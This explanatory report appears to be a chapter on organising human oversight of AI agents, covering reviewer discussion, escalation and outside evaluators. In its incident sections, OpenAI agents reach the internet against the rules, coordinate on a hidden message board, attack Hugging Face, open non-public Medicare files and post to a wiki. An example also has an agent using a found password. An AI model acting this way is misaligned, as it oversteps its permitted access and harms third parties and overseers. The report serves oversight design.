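However, the individuals' answers did improve on average. The average squared error of individual estimates always equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. In the five-reviewer example, that is 2,150 = 100 + 2,050 at the start and 612.5 = 100 + 512.5 after everyone moves halfway to the average. So when estimates converge and the group's error stays the same, individual estimates must be closer to the truth on average. This helps a company a lot if it acts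 on a single reviewer's estimate, but not at all if it averages its reviewers' estimates.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They had 1,360 people, working online in groups of 40, estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Each person answered three times. In some groups, everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours. In others, one central person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only the central person's answer. People in the control groups saw no one else's answers.

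| Condition | Error of the group's average, first answers | Error, third answers |
|---|---|---|
| No information about others | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, whose answer lay in the direction of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, whose answer lay in the opposite direction | 0.84 | 1.01 |

(The errors are in standard deviations of the first answers.)

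The average answer became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups in which everyone had four neighbours. Becker and colleagues attribute this to people with larger errors revising their answers more than people with smaller errors did, a pattern that held even after allowing for how far each person was from their neighbours' average.

The results for central people match the five-reviewer example, though a central person can help without being accurate. If the group's average is 110 and the truth is 100, a central person who says 70 is further off than the group but still moves the average in the right direction.

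Choosing a good central person in advance would also have been hard, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another (correlations were about 0.03 to 0.04). Reviewers of AI agents may be more consistent. For example, a database administrator probably judges deletions consistently better than most colleagues, and a company can check this with planted transcripts before letting that person make the final decisions.

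### Why the experiments disagree

Whether discussion helps depends partly on the group's first estimates. Zurich participants mostly guessed too low, but a few guessed wildly high. The population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre, and the median first answer was 130, but the average was 2,644. Seeing the average therefore pushed people's estimates up, which at first brought most of them closer to the truth. If the group had tended to guess too high, the same push would have made their estimates worse. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated the Zurich experiment and concluded that it makes little sense to ask whether influence is good or bad in general, because the result depends on how accurate and how varied the first estimates are.

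*When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed four experiments, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. The data covered 2,885 people in 99 groups, who produced 687 group estimates. For each task, the researchers measured whether the first estimates looked more like a bell curve or had a long tail of very high guesses. They compared this with how *centralised* the influence was, meaning how much more a few people's estimates counted than everyone else's.

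How well groups did depended on both the distribution of their estimates and how concentrated influence was. Groups did better with equal influence when estimates were bell-shaped, and with concentrated influence when estimates had a long tail. But Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, still calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds.

Concentrating influence in one person, chosen more or less at random, can help when one reviewer makes a large mistake. Suppose the five reviewers had said 60, 80, 90, 120 and 900. The last estimate raises the average to 250. If any of the other four dominates with a weight of 60%, the group's estimate falls to between 155 and 185, which is closer to the true value of 100. If the fifth dominates, it rises to 575. A randomly chosen dominant member therefore improves the estimate four times out of five,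 but the error in the fifth case is so large that the average error is 150, the same as with equal weights.

Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is about how often a centralised group does better, not by how much. An organisation that worries about rare disasters should also care about the size of the errors. It can deal with wild guesses more simply by taking the median, which is 90 in this example.

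The reanalysis also depends on the modelling assumption that any interaction is more centralised than none, because some people always turn out to be more talkative or persuasive. The researchers did not observe who influenced whom in every discussion.

Long tails matter when reviewers estimate quantities without an upper limit, such as how many records an agent exposed. They matter much less for the usual judgment of whether a transcript is harmful, because a reviewer's estimate of the probability of harm can't exceed 100%. For that judgment, the reanalysis gives little reason to let one person dominate.

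### What talking adds

In the experiments by Lorenz and Becker, participants saw numbers but could not ask about the reasoning behind them. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people could talk. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people each answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

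The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. Answering a second time doesn't by itself explain the improvement, because on questions the groups hadn't discussed, averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced error by less than 3%.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the groups' answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, but the real groups were more accurate than all seven. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the most important way they had reached agreement, at 7.7 out of 10. Following whoever sounded most confident came next, with ratings between 6.0 and 6.9 depending on the question. People are also likely to describe their own discussions flatteringly.

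The result depends on having several groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten people's. Navajas and colleagues found that discussion brought answers within a group closer together but pushed different groups' answers further apart, so averaging across groups removed much of the error. A company that sends a difficult transcript to a single panel of five can't count on this benefit. If it has ten reviewers, it could run two panels and compare their conclusions.

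The people in this experiment estimated quantities. They did not oversee an AI system or look for harm. They also had no hidden profile to solve, because nobody had given them different pieces of the answer.

### Facts that only one person knows

People who know different facts don't always share them when they discuss a decision. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had students read about candidates for student president and then choose one in groups of four. When the facts in favour of the best candidate were scattered among the members, groups tended to choose the candidate most members had preferred before the discussion.

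One cause is that a fact is more likely to come up when more reviewers know it, so the discussion is mostly about what everyone already knew. Suppose five reviewers hold a short meeting, and each mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A fact that all five know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, while a fact that only one of them knows comes up 40% of the time. If the panel needs two such facts from two different people, as with the invoices and the failed backup, both come up in only 16% of meetings.

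The real odds could be worse, because a reviewer who thinks the deletion was harmless has no obvious reason to mention what was in the folder. They may also not want to prolong a meeting where everyone agrees.

A form could improve these odds by asking each reviewer beforehand what they know about the affected files and whether anyone could restore them. If this raised the chance of mentioning each fact to 90%, both decisive facts would come up in 81% of cases. Giving each reviewer a responsibility that the others know about might have a similar effect. If one reviewer is in charge of checking backups, the others know whom to ask.

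Hidden profiles also make it harder to choose which cases to discuss. Discussing only disagreements saves time, but it would miss the invoice case, which both reviewers passed. A company could catch some of these cases by also discussing a random sample of transcripts that both reviewers passed, or every transcript in which the agent deleted something.

### Consensus meetings in breast screening

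Norway's breast-screening programme uses discussion on a large scale, though it does not oversee AI. Two radiologists independently score each woman's mammograms from 1 to 5 for the probability of cancer. If either gives a score of 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall her. These meetings are important because the two radiologists had disagreed about 23.6% of the cancers found by screening.

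According to *Screening-detected breast cancers*, 76,375 screenings went to the meetings, including those that both radiologists had found suspicious, and 40,312 were dismissed there. These dismissals were followed by 117 interval cancers, or about 2.9 per 1,000. They made up 6.5% of all interval cancers, which implies a rate of about 1.8 per 1,000 among women whose mammograms neither radiologist had found suspicious. Women whose cases were dismissed therefore had a somewhat higher risk than women cleared by both radiologists, but the difference was about 1 per 1,000.

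The meetings thus sorted cases well. The records don't establish that discussion was the reason, because the same cases weren't also decided by a single arbitrator or a vote for comparison. Some of the 117 cancers may also have been invisible at the time, in which case no procedure would have found them.

An Irish centre holds meetings only for cases on which two readers disagree. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, a trade-press article, describes a study of 187,333 screenings there between 2010 and 2014. Panels of three to five radiologists met every two weeks to discuss the 1.3% of screenings that had produced disagreement, and referred 40% of these women for further tests. The women they referred made up 13.5% of all those who had further tests and accounted for 9.4% of the cancers. They were therefore about two-thirds as likely as the other women tested to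 have cancer, which is a good yield for cases difficult enough that two specialists disagreed.

Some panel members may have read the same mammograms earlier. They can point to whatever caused concern, but they may also defend their first verdict. It would help to have the other members write down their views before the original readers speak.

Panels also take more staff time than a single arbitrator. The transcript company's two reviewers disagree on about 100 of 1,000 transcripts. If three people discuss each disputed transcript for five minutes, the meetings take 25 staff hours. One arbitrator spending five minutes on each would need a little over 8. The discussion would have to improve decisions enough to justify the extra 17 hours.

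### Discussion among people who judge AI systems

Developers train many AI systems on human ratings of their outputs. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks whether letting raters discuss their preferences first would improve *alignment*. Alignment here means that the trained system's outputs are actually good, even when raters can't easily tell. The agenda cites the work by Navajas and colleagues as a reason to think discussion might help.

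The stakes are higher when ratings are used to train a system than in a single decision. Many of raters' unrelated mistakes cancel out over thousands of ratings, but if discussion leads raters to share a mistaken preference, such as favouring answers that sound confident, the ratings will consistently reward it and the system can learn it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came close to testing AISI's question. They studied *debate*, a proposed method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, and the 507 human participants were not experts in these subjects.

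In one part of the study, people chose an answer, read a debate and chose again. They then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. After the discussion, each person gave a final answer individually.

| Stage | Share of people who were right |
|---|---|
| Before reading the debate | 52.0% |
| After reading it | 63.0% |
| After discussing it | 62.2% |

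The discussion made no difference. The percentages fit 80 correct answers out of 127 before it and 79 after it.

Carro and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if groups had simply voted after reading the debates. Individual judgments from the same pool were right 61.3% of the time, ordinary votes 62.5%, and votes weighted by each person's stated confidence 65.3%. The researchers present weighted voting as the best method, and it was the most accurate of those they tried with people. Voting added only one to four points, though, and most of the improvement came from reading the debate.

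Discussion probably added so little partly because everyone in a group had just read the same arguments for both sides, so few people would have had a decisive fact that the others lacked. The experiment is good evidence that talking does little for people who share the same evidence and have no special expertise. It is much weaker evidence about whether talking would help a security engineer and a database administrator who notice different lines of a transcript. It also doesn't fully answer AISI's question, because nobody trained a model on the resulting judgments.

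In another part of the study, each participant discussed the question with two AI models, one assigned to each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI discussion partners that argue for fixed positions may add little to what the debate has already covered.

The researchers also had panels of AI models judge the debates, after instructing some models to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. The panels showed clear signs of conformity. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, those in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that mixed different models and didn't have to agree, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. These results may not carry over to people, but a company that has several AI assistants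 confer before advising a reviewer should probably use different models and let them disagree.

### Anonymous rounds

The *Delphi method* is meant to pool people's reasons without letting the most senior or loudest person decide. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it in the mid-twentieth century. Each expert gives an estimate privately, usually with reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary without names, and everyone may revise their estimates. After a few rounds, the facilitator takes the average or median.

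Suppose the five reviewers who estimated the deleted files used this method. Reviewer E, who said 190, explains that the log contains 190 lines about deletions. In the next round, someone replies that the log has two lines for every deleted file, and E revises the estimate to 95. In an open meeting where E is the most senior person present, a junior colleague might still raise this objection, but doing so would take more courage.

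Tian and colleagues cite evidence that, in many fields, Delphi groups make better decisions than groups that hold uncontrolled discussions. They also report that participants in Delphi experiments who had good reasons for an unusual estimate tended to keep it, while those without strong convictions changed theirs. The people who kept their estimates were more accurate. This pattern fits the results from Becker's networks. Anonymity may help, because it is easier to keep an unusual estimate when nobody knows whose it is.

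In Almaatouq and colleagues' analysis, Delphi is relatively decentralised and open discussion is centralised. Delphi should therefore do better when estimates follow a bell curve, and open discussion should more often do better when they have a long tail of extreme values. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), a follow-up to the reanalysis, uses this difference to explain why open discussion only sometimes beats exchanging numerical estimates.

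| | Open discussion | Delphi rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of rank and confidence | Can be strong | Weaker, if people stay anonymous |
| Facts known to one person | Colleagues can ask about them at once | Come out only if someone writes them down |
| Record of first verdicts | Only if reviewers enter them beforehand | Automatic |
| Time | Minutes, but everyone must be present | Hours or days, at each person's convenience |

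Delphi has weaknesses for oversight. Two reviewers can't be anonymous to each other, and in a team of five, colleagues may recognise someone's writing or area of expertise. The method is too slow when an agent is waiting for permission to act. The facilitator also has a lot of influence, like the central person in Becker's networks. If the facilitator leaves the note about the failed backup out of the summary, the other reviewers won't learn of it. Circulating all the reasons in full avoids this if the group is small enough for everyone to read them.

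It is less clear whether the summary should say how confident each person was. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. Yet *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier work in which seeing other people's confidence made participants' predictions worse. A company could therefore weight the final votes by each reviewer's confidence rating without showing the ratings to other reviewers.

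For a dispute over a single transcript, a shortened version may be enough. Each reviewer records a verdict and the lines that support it, reads the other's lines and may ask one written question. If they still disagree, the case goes to an arbitrator, who sees both original verdicts and any questions and answers. Nobody has tested this version on people overseeing AI agents, but a company could do so by planting transcripts and giving each reviewer only half of the background needed to recognise the harm.

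## How a reviewer's concern reaches someone who can act

An agent may still be running when an arbitrator rules that its transcript shows harm. Someone must then tell a person who can halt the agent, and that person must act. Detecting a problem, reporting it and stopping the system are separate tasks, and an organisation can be good at one and bad at the others. *Escalation* means passing a concern to someone with more authority, information or expertise.

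Reviewers need a way to escalate risks they can't remove themselves. In the Dagstuhl framework, someone doing real-time oversight can alert the people responsible for systemic oversight, who may be able to retrain or redesign the system. Gaube and colleagues cite unclear escalation as an example of a risk from the oversight task itself. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, which creates an illusion of human control.

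### One concern, four steps

Suppose a reviewer opens a transcript at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon and sees that an agent, without being asked, logged in to a supplier's server with a password it had come across in a shared document. Thirty copies of the agent are still working.

The reviewer has to tell a security specialist, who has to confirm the problem and tell the operations manager. The manager has to halt all the copies. Finally, the company has to tell the supplier, because only the supplier can change the password and check what else the agent opened.

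| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Reviewer tells the specialist | *A reason to stay silent:* the reviewer is behind on a daily quota, or raised a false alarm last week. *No recipient:* the form goes to a mailbox that nobody reads until Monday |
| Specialist tells the manager | *Lost context:* the ticket reads "unusual login, low severity" and omits that nobody had asked for it |
| Manager halts the agents | *No authority:* the manager can halt the team's own agents but not the copies that other departments run |
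| Company tells the supplier | *Delay:* the lawyers want the full facts first. *No recipient:* the company has only the address of the supplier's sales office |

These failures can also happen at other steps, and they are hard to notice because the person who passed the concern on usually thinks the job is done. A reviewer who hears nothing back can't tell whether the specialist dismissed the concern or never saw it. The company could require the specialist to reply within an hour with a name and a decision. If no reply comes, the reviewer would phone the next person on a list.

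### How small losses multiply

If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the share of concerns that get all the way through is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66%. A reviewer who flags 16 of the 20 harmful transcripts would then see about 10.5 of them dealt with fully. To deliver 90% of concerns, each step would have to succeed 97.4% of the time.

Improving the steps can help more than improving the reviewer. If training halved the reviewer's misses, from 4 to 2, the company would deal with 11.8 harmful transcripts. If the company instead halved the failures at each step, so that each succeeded 95% of the time, it would deal with 13.

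The steps may not fail independently. If a concern is alarming enough for the specialist to pass it on, the manager probably will too, so the true figure could be higher than 66%. A company can measure the true figure by sending test concerns through the same steps, at night and on weekends as well as during working hours, and recording where each one stops.

The people who pass a concern along can also filter out false flags, so removing a step isn't always an improvement. The reviewer's 16 correct flags come with 49 false ones. If every flag went straight to the operations manager, the manager would soon have the same trouble as people who answer approval prompts all day.

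Each step also takes time, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. One remedy is to let the reviewer pause that one agent while the specialist checks. If a pause costs $50 in lost work, pausing on all 65 flags costs $3,250, or about $200 for each harmful task interrupted. That is cheap if the agent can wipe a database. A pause helps only if the reviewer reads the transcript before the damage is complete.

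### A second line for the same concern

The company could add a parallel line, such as a safety office with its own specialist and power to halt agents. If the reviewer reports to both and the lines fail independently, at least one delivers the concern with probability 1 − (1 − 0.656)², or 88%. In practice the lines usually share some steps, since both depend on the reviewer's decision to speak up and both may end with the same person.

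| Arrangement, each step succeeding 90% of the time | Concerns delivered |
|---|---|
| One line of four steps | 66% |
| Two lines that share the first and last steps | 78% |
| Two lines that share the first step | 83% |
| Two entirely separate lines | 88% |

When a concern can travel by more than one reporting line, the most important step to keep separate is the one where somebody has a reason to block it. Suppose the reviewer's manager wants to launch a product and passes on only 30% of concerns that would delay it. A line through that manager delivers 22% of such concerns. Adding a second line through the same manager raises the figure only to 28%, even if every other step is separate. Instead adding a line that bypasses the manager, and works as well as the ordinary one, raises it to 73%.

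Sending a concern to both the manager and the safety office has drawbacks. The safety office receives more false alarms and may know less about the system than the manager does. Each recipient may also leave the matter to the other, as pairs of people monitoring the same machine did in the Berlin experiments. A shared log that names the one person handling the concern would reduce that risk.

A channel that bypasses management is also useless if people are afraid to use it. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about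 searches of their personal phones.

The public statements don't settle who is right, but either way, employees who hear about the dispute may become more cautious because they can't tell what they are allowed to pass on. A written list of what employees can tell an evaluator without asking permission would help more than a general promise of openness.

### Hugging Face: a warning that lost its context

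In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The first warning had come in late May, when, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to.

OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They dealt with the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed. Someone had detected the problem, but the people with the authority to act didn't get that information in a form they could use.

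| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the first signs |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, whose leaders don't know their significance |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement, having notified Hugging Face |

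The victim's announcement had therefore been public for four days before OpenAI made the connection. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites a talk that OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to have some login credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. This was a hidden profile split between two companies. OpenAI knew which credentials its agents had, Hugging Face knew which ones the attacker had used, and they put the facts together in a single conversation.

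OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident and that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response. A better-informed response on 5 July might not have prevented the attack, however, because the responders could still have underestimated the agents.

OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It has also set up its monitoring software to page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

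Under the 30-minute rule, a responder who can't decide what to do pauses the system, rather than leaving it running as in an ordinary procedure. The rule still depends on someone answering the page and on the alert having the right severity. OpenAI's longer-term aim is for software to shut down severe cases automatically, which would remove the need for a person to act but also the chance for a person to catch a mistaken alert.

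The monitoring software reads a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI had used the software widely before July, but not on the tests that led to the attack. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. OpenAI estimates that the current software would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

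That estimate probably overstates the software's ability, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. A page would also have completed only the first step. The late-May observations were a warning too, and they came much more than a day before the attack.

OpenAI says it moved people to security, safety and alignment work during a pause in training, but it gives no numbers, so readers can't tell whether enough people are available to answer the pages.

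### Medicare: 88 days from breach to shutdown

The second case shows what can happen when a concern has to reach someone outside the company. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

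| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
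| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack, and the portal's operators hadn't noticed anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

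The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the government it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". This explanation has some merit, because a company searching through billions of agent runs will find many suspicious events that turn out to be harmless, and agencies that receive a warning about each one may stop reading them.

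The company could send a short notice on the first day, naming the affected website and a person to call, and send a complete report later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, came close to this position at a parliamentary hearing in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that it is "better to inform even with partial information", and that the company should use all the right channels.

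The channel itself was a problem. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to a public address for reporting security weaknesses. The agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and began to verify it on Monday. Phoning a named official would probably have saved several days, as would asking the agency to confirm receipt and trying again if nobody did.

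More time passed inside the government. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact, and its head of information security planned to brief the minister's office at a regular meeting. The AI Safety Institute wasn't on the agency's list. A member of the minister's staff raised the institute on 19 September, partly because people would ask when it had been told. The agency had correctly treated the matter as a computer-security incident, but that left out the public body most likely to understand why an AI agent had behaved that way.

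The rating was reasonable, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The delay still mattered because the portal stayed online with the same weakness for 88 days. OpenAI also chose the address before the agency had rated anything, so a report of stolen patient records might have waited in the same inbox.

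Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it. The agency therefore depended on a report from OpenAI, which had an obvious reason to stay silent. OpenAI did report the breach, and says it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents. But it had not publicly disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on an old German wiki and published a report, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

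OpenAI later announced time limits for public disclosure. According to a news report quoted in a released email from a member of the minister's staff, the limits are six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. About 20 business days passed between 12 August and 10 September, so a 12-day limit on telling victims would have helped. But the announced limits apply to public reports, and OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. A limit that runs from the day someone first records the incident would be harder to extend.

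OpenAI apologised at the end of September and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. It also told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering.

### Institutionalised distrust

In both cases, much depended on people choosing to pass on bad news. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues against relying on overseers to do their job well, because they may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. He would build distrust of them into the institution instead.

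The idea comes from the theory of democracy. Voters can trust a government partly because elections, courts and a free press don't rely on politicians being honest. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka calls this a paradox, since rules based on distrust make trust more reasonable. Laux applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that the public has more reason to trust AI systems if it knows that someone checks their overseers.

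He proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In the transcript company, they might work as follows. Reviewers give reasons for their verdicts and serve fixed terms. No one can clear a serious case alone. The department that profits from the agent doesn't decide whether it is safe. Someone harmed by a decision can challenge it, and the company publishes how often it overrules its reviewers.

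These rules would make it harder for the manager with the Monday launch to quietly dismiss a concern. The manager would have to write down a reason and get a second person to agree, and an auditor could read the reason later.

Each of these measures has a drawback. Writing reasons for 1,000 verdicts at five minutes each takes 83 hours. Asking for reasons only when a reviewer flags a transcript cuts this to about five and a half hours, but it discourages flagging by making it more work than passing. Also asking for reasons on an equal number of randomly chosen passes would remove some of that disincentive and take about 11 hours in total. With fixed terms, reviewers leave just as they have learned how the agent tends to fail.

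Requiring a collective decision can also delay halting an agent, the step that most needs to be fast. If two managers must consent to a halt, and each is available 90% of the time, the company can halt the agent promptly only 81% of the time. It would be better to let either manager halt the agent and require both to restart it, because wrongly letting an agent run is usually more dangerous than wrongly halting it.

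People who feel distrusted may also put in less effort, or write reasons to protect themselves rather than to inform. Laux's proposal is an argument about how institutions should work, and how it would affect the amount of harm reviewers catch is an open question. The Berlin experiments are mildly encouraging, since the prospect of individual feedback seemed to prevent loafing.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

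An *embedded evaluator* is an outside specialist who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Embedded evaluators put part of Laux's recommendations into practice and give staff a way to raise concerns without going through their own managers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September.

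Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

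METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet a different commitment, the voluntary accord it and other companies signed at the White House in September.

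One argument for embedding evaluators is timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, whereas the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But OpenAI's account of the incident supports the point, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only and so would never have had a test before public release.

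OpenAI's own staff saw signs of the problem in May, and an embedded outside evaluator could have overlooked their significance too. The evaluator would more plausibly have helped by giving the team that saw the signs someone else to tell, who had no stake in keeping the tests running.

Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it directly pays another embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue against such commercial ties. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but its evaluators could still hesitate to upset a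 business partner.

The right to publish doesn't give an evaluator the authority to stop a system. The threat of a critical report may make managers more careful over months, but the attack on Hugging Face took days. To help in an emergency, an evaluator would need a way to page the people who can pause a run, and those people would have to treat the page as seriously as one from their own staff.

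## Whether to restrict informal communication among reviewers

Reporting lines and outside evaluators help only once somebody has decided that a concern is worth reporting. Reviewers also notice things they would never report but might mention to a colleague over lunch, such as an agent opening odd folders that week. In the same conversations, they pass on gossip and mistakes and ask for help. The transcript company could forbid informal communication to keep its reviewers' judgments independent, or encourage it so that they learn from each other.

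A restriction can apply to the timing of talk, its content or its form:

| What the rule limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Timing | Reviewers may not discuss a transcript until both have entered verdicts |
| Content: one case | Reviewers may not discuss transcript 412 |
| Content: general patterns | Reviewers may not tell each other which alerts tend to be false |
| Content: workplace concerns | Reviewers may not discuss quotas, pay or managers in the company chat |
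| Form | Reviewers may discuss their work only in a channel that the company records |

Barring reviewers from discussing transcript 412 keeps the first verdict on it from influencing the second. A ban on discussing quotas has no such benefit, and it may hide why reviewers have started to skim.

### The case for restriction

A company pays for a second reviewer because that person may catch what the first one missed. The argument for restricting informal talk among reviewers is that such talk makes their errors more alike, spreads unverified reassurances, leaks sensitive material, and helps a manipulator who has won over one reviewer reach the others. If the talk brings little benefit, the company should restrict it.

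False reassurance can do harm even if nobody discusses a particular transcript. Suppose the company's software raises an alert whenever an agent changes its own permissions. A reviewer has checked 20 of these alerts, found nothing wrong, and tells everyone that this type of alert is noise. Colleagues begin to skim the transcripts that carry it, and each one's hit rate on the harmful ones falls from 80% to 50%. If a flag from either reviewer counts and their errors are otherwise independent, a pair now catches

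1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

of those harmful transcripts, compared with 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% before. The share that gets past both reviewers rises from 4% to 25%. If only one of the two had heard the rumour, the pair would still catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%.

The rumour might be true, in which case it saves everyone time, but 20 alerts are weak evidence. If 5% of the alerts were real, a reviewer who recognised every real one would still have a 36% chance of seeing none in 20, but only a 0.6% chance of seeing none in 100. Five reviewers who had each checked 20 different alerts could therefore test the rumour quite well by combining their results. The rumour does harm because people pass on the conclusion without saying how many alerts were checked.

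Leaks are a simpler reason for restriction. Transcripts may contain customers' files and passwords, and a reviewer who pastes a few lines into a private chat creates a copy that the company can't delete. Reviewers can also leak the test. If one of them notices that all the planted transcripts involve the same invented customer and tells the others, they will all catch the plants. The company will then measure a hit rate of nearly 100%, even if reviewers still miss a fifth of the real harms. A rule against discussing suspected plants has almost no downside and protects the company's best measurement of how many harms reviewers catch.

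### How a manipulator could reach reviewers

Someone who wants to get a harmful task past review may find it easier to influence the reviewers than to defeat the software. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines this danger using *threat modelling*, a standard method in computer security. The analyst maps who exchanges information with whom, lists what needs protection, works out how an attacker could damage it, and looks for safeguards. The paper's list includes the usual items, such as confidential data, and also Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, one of which is self-control.

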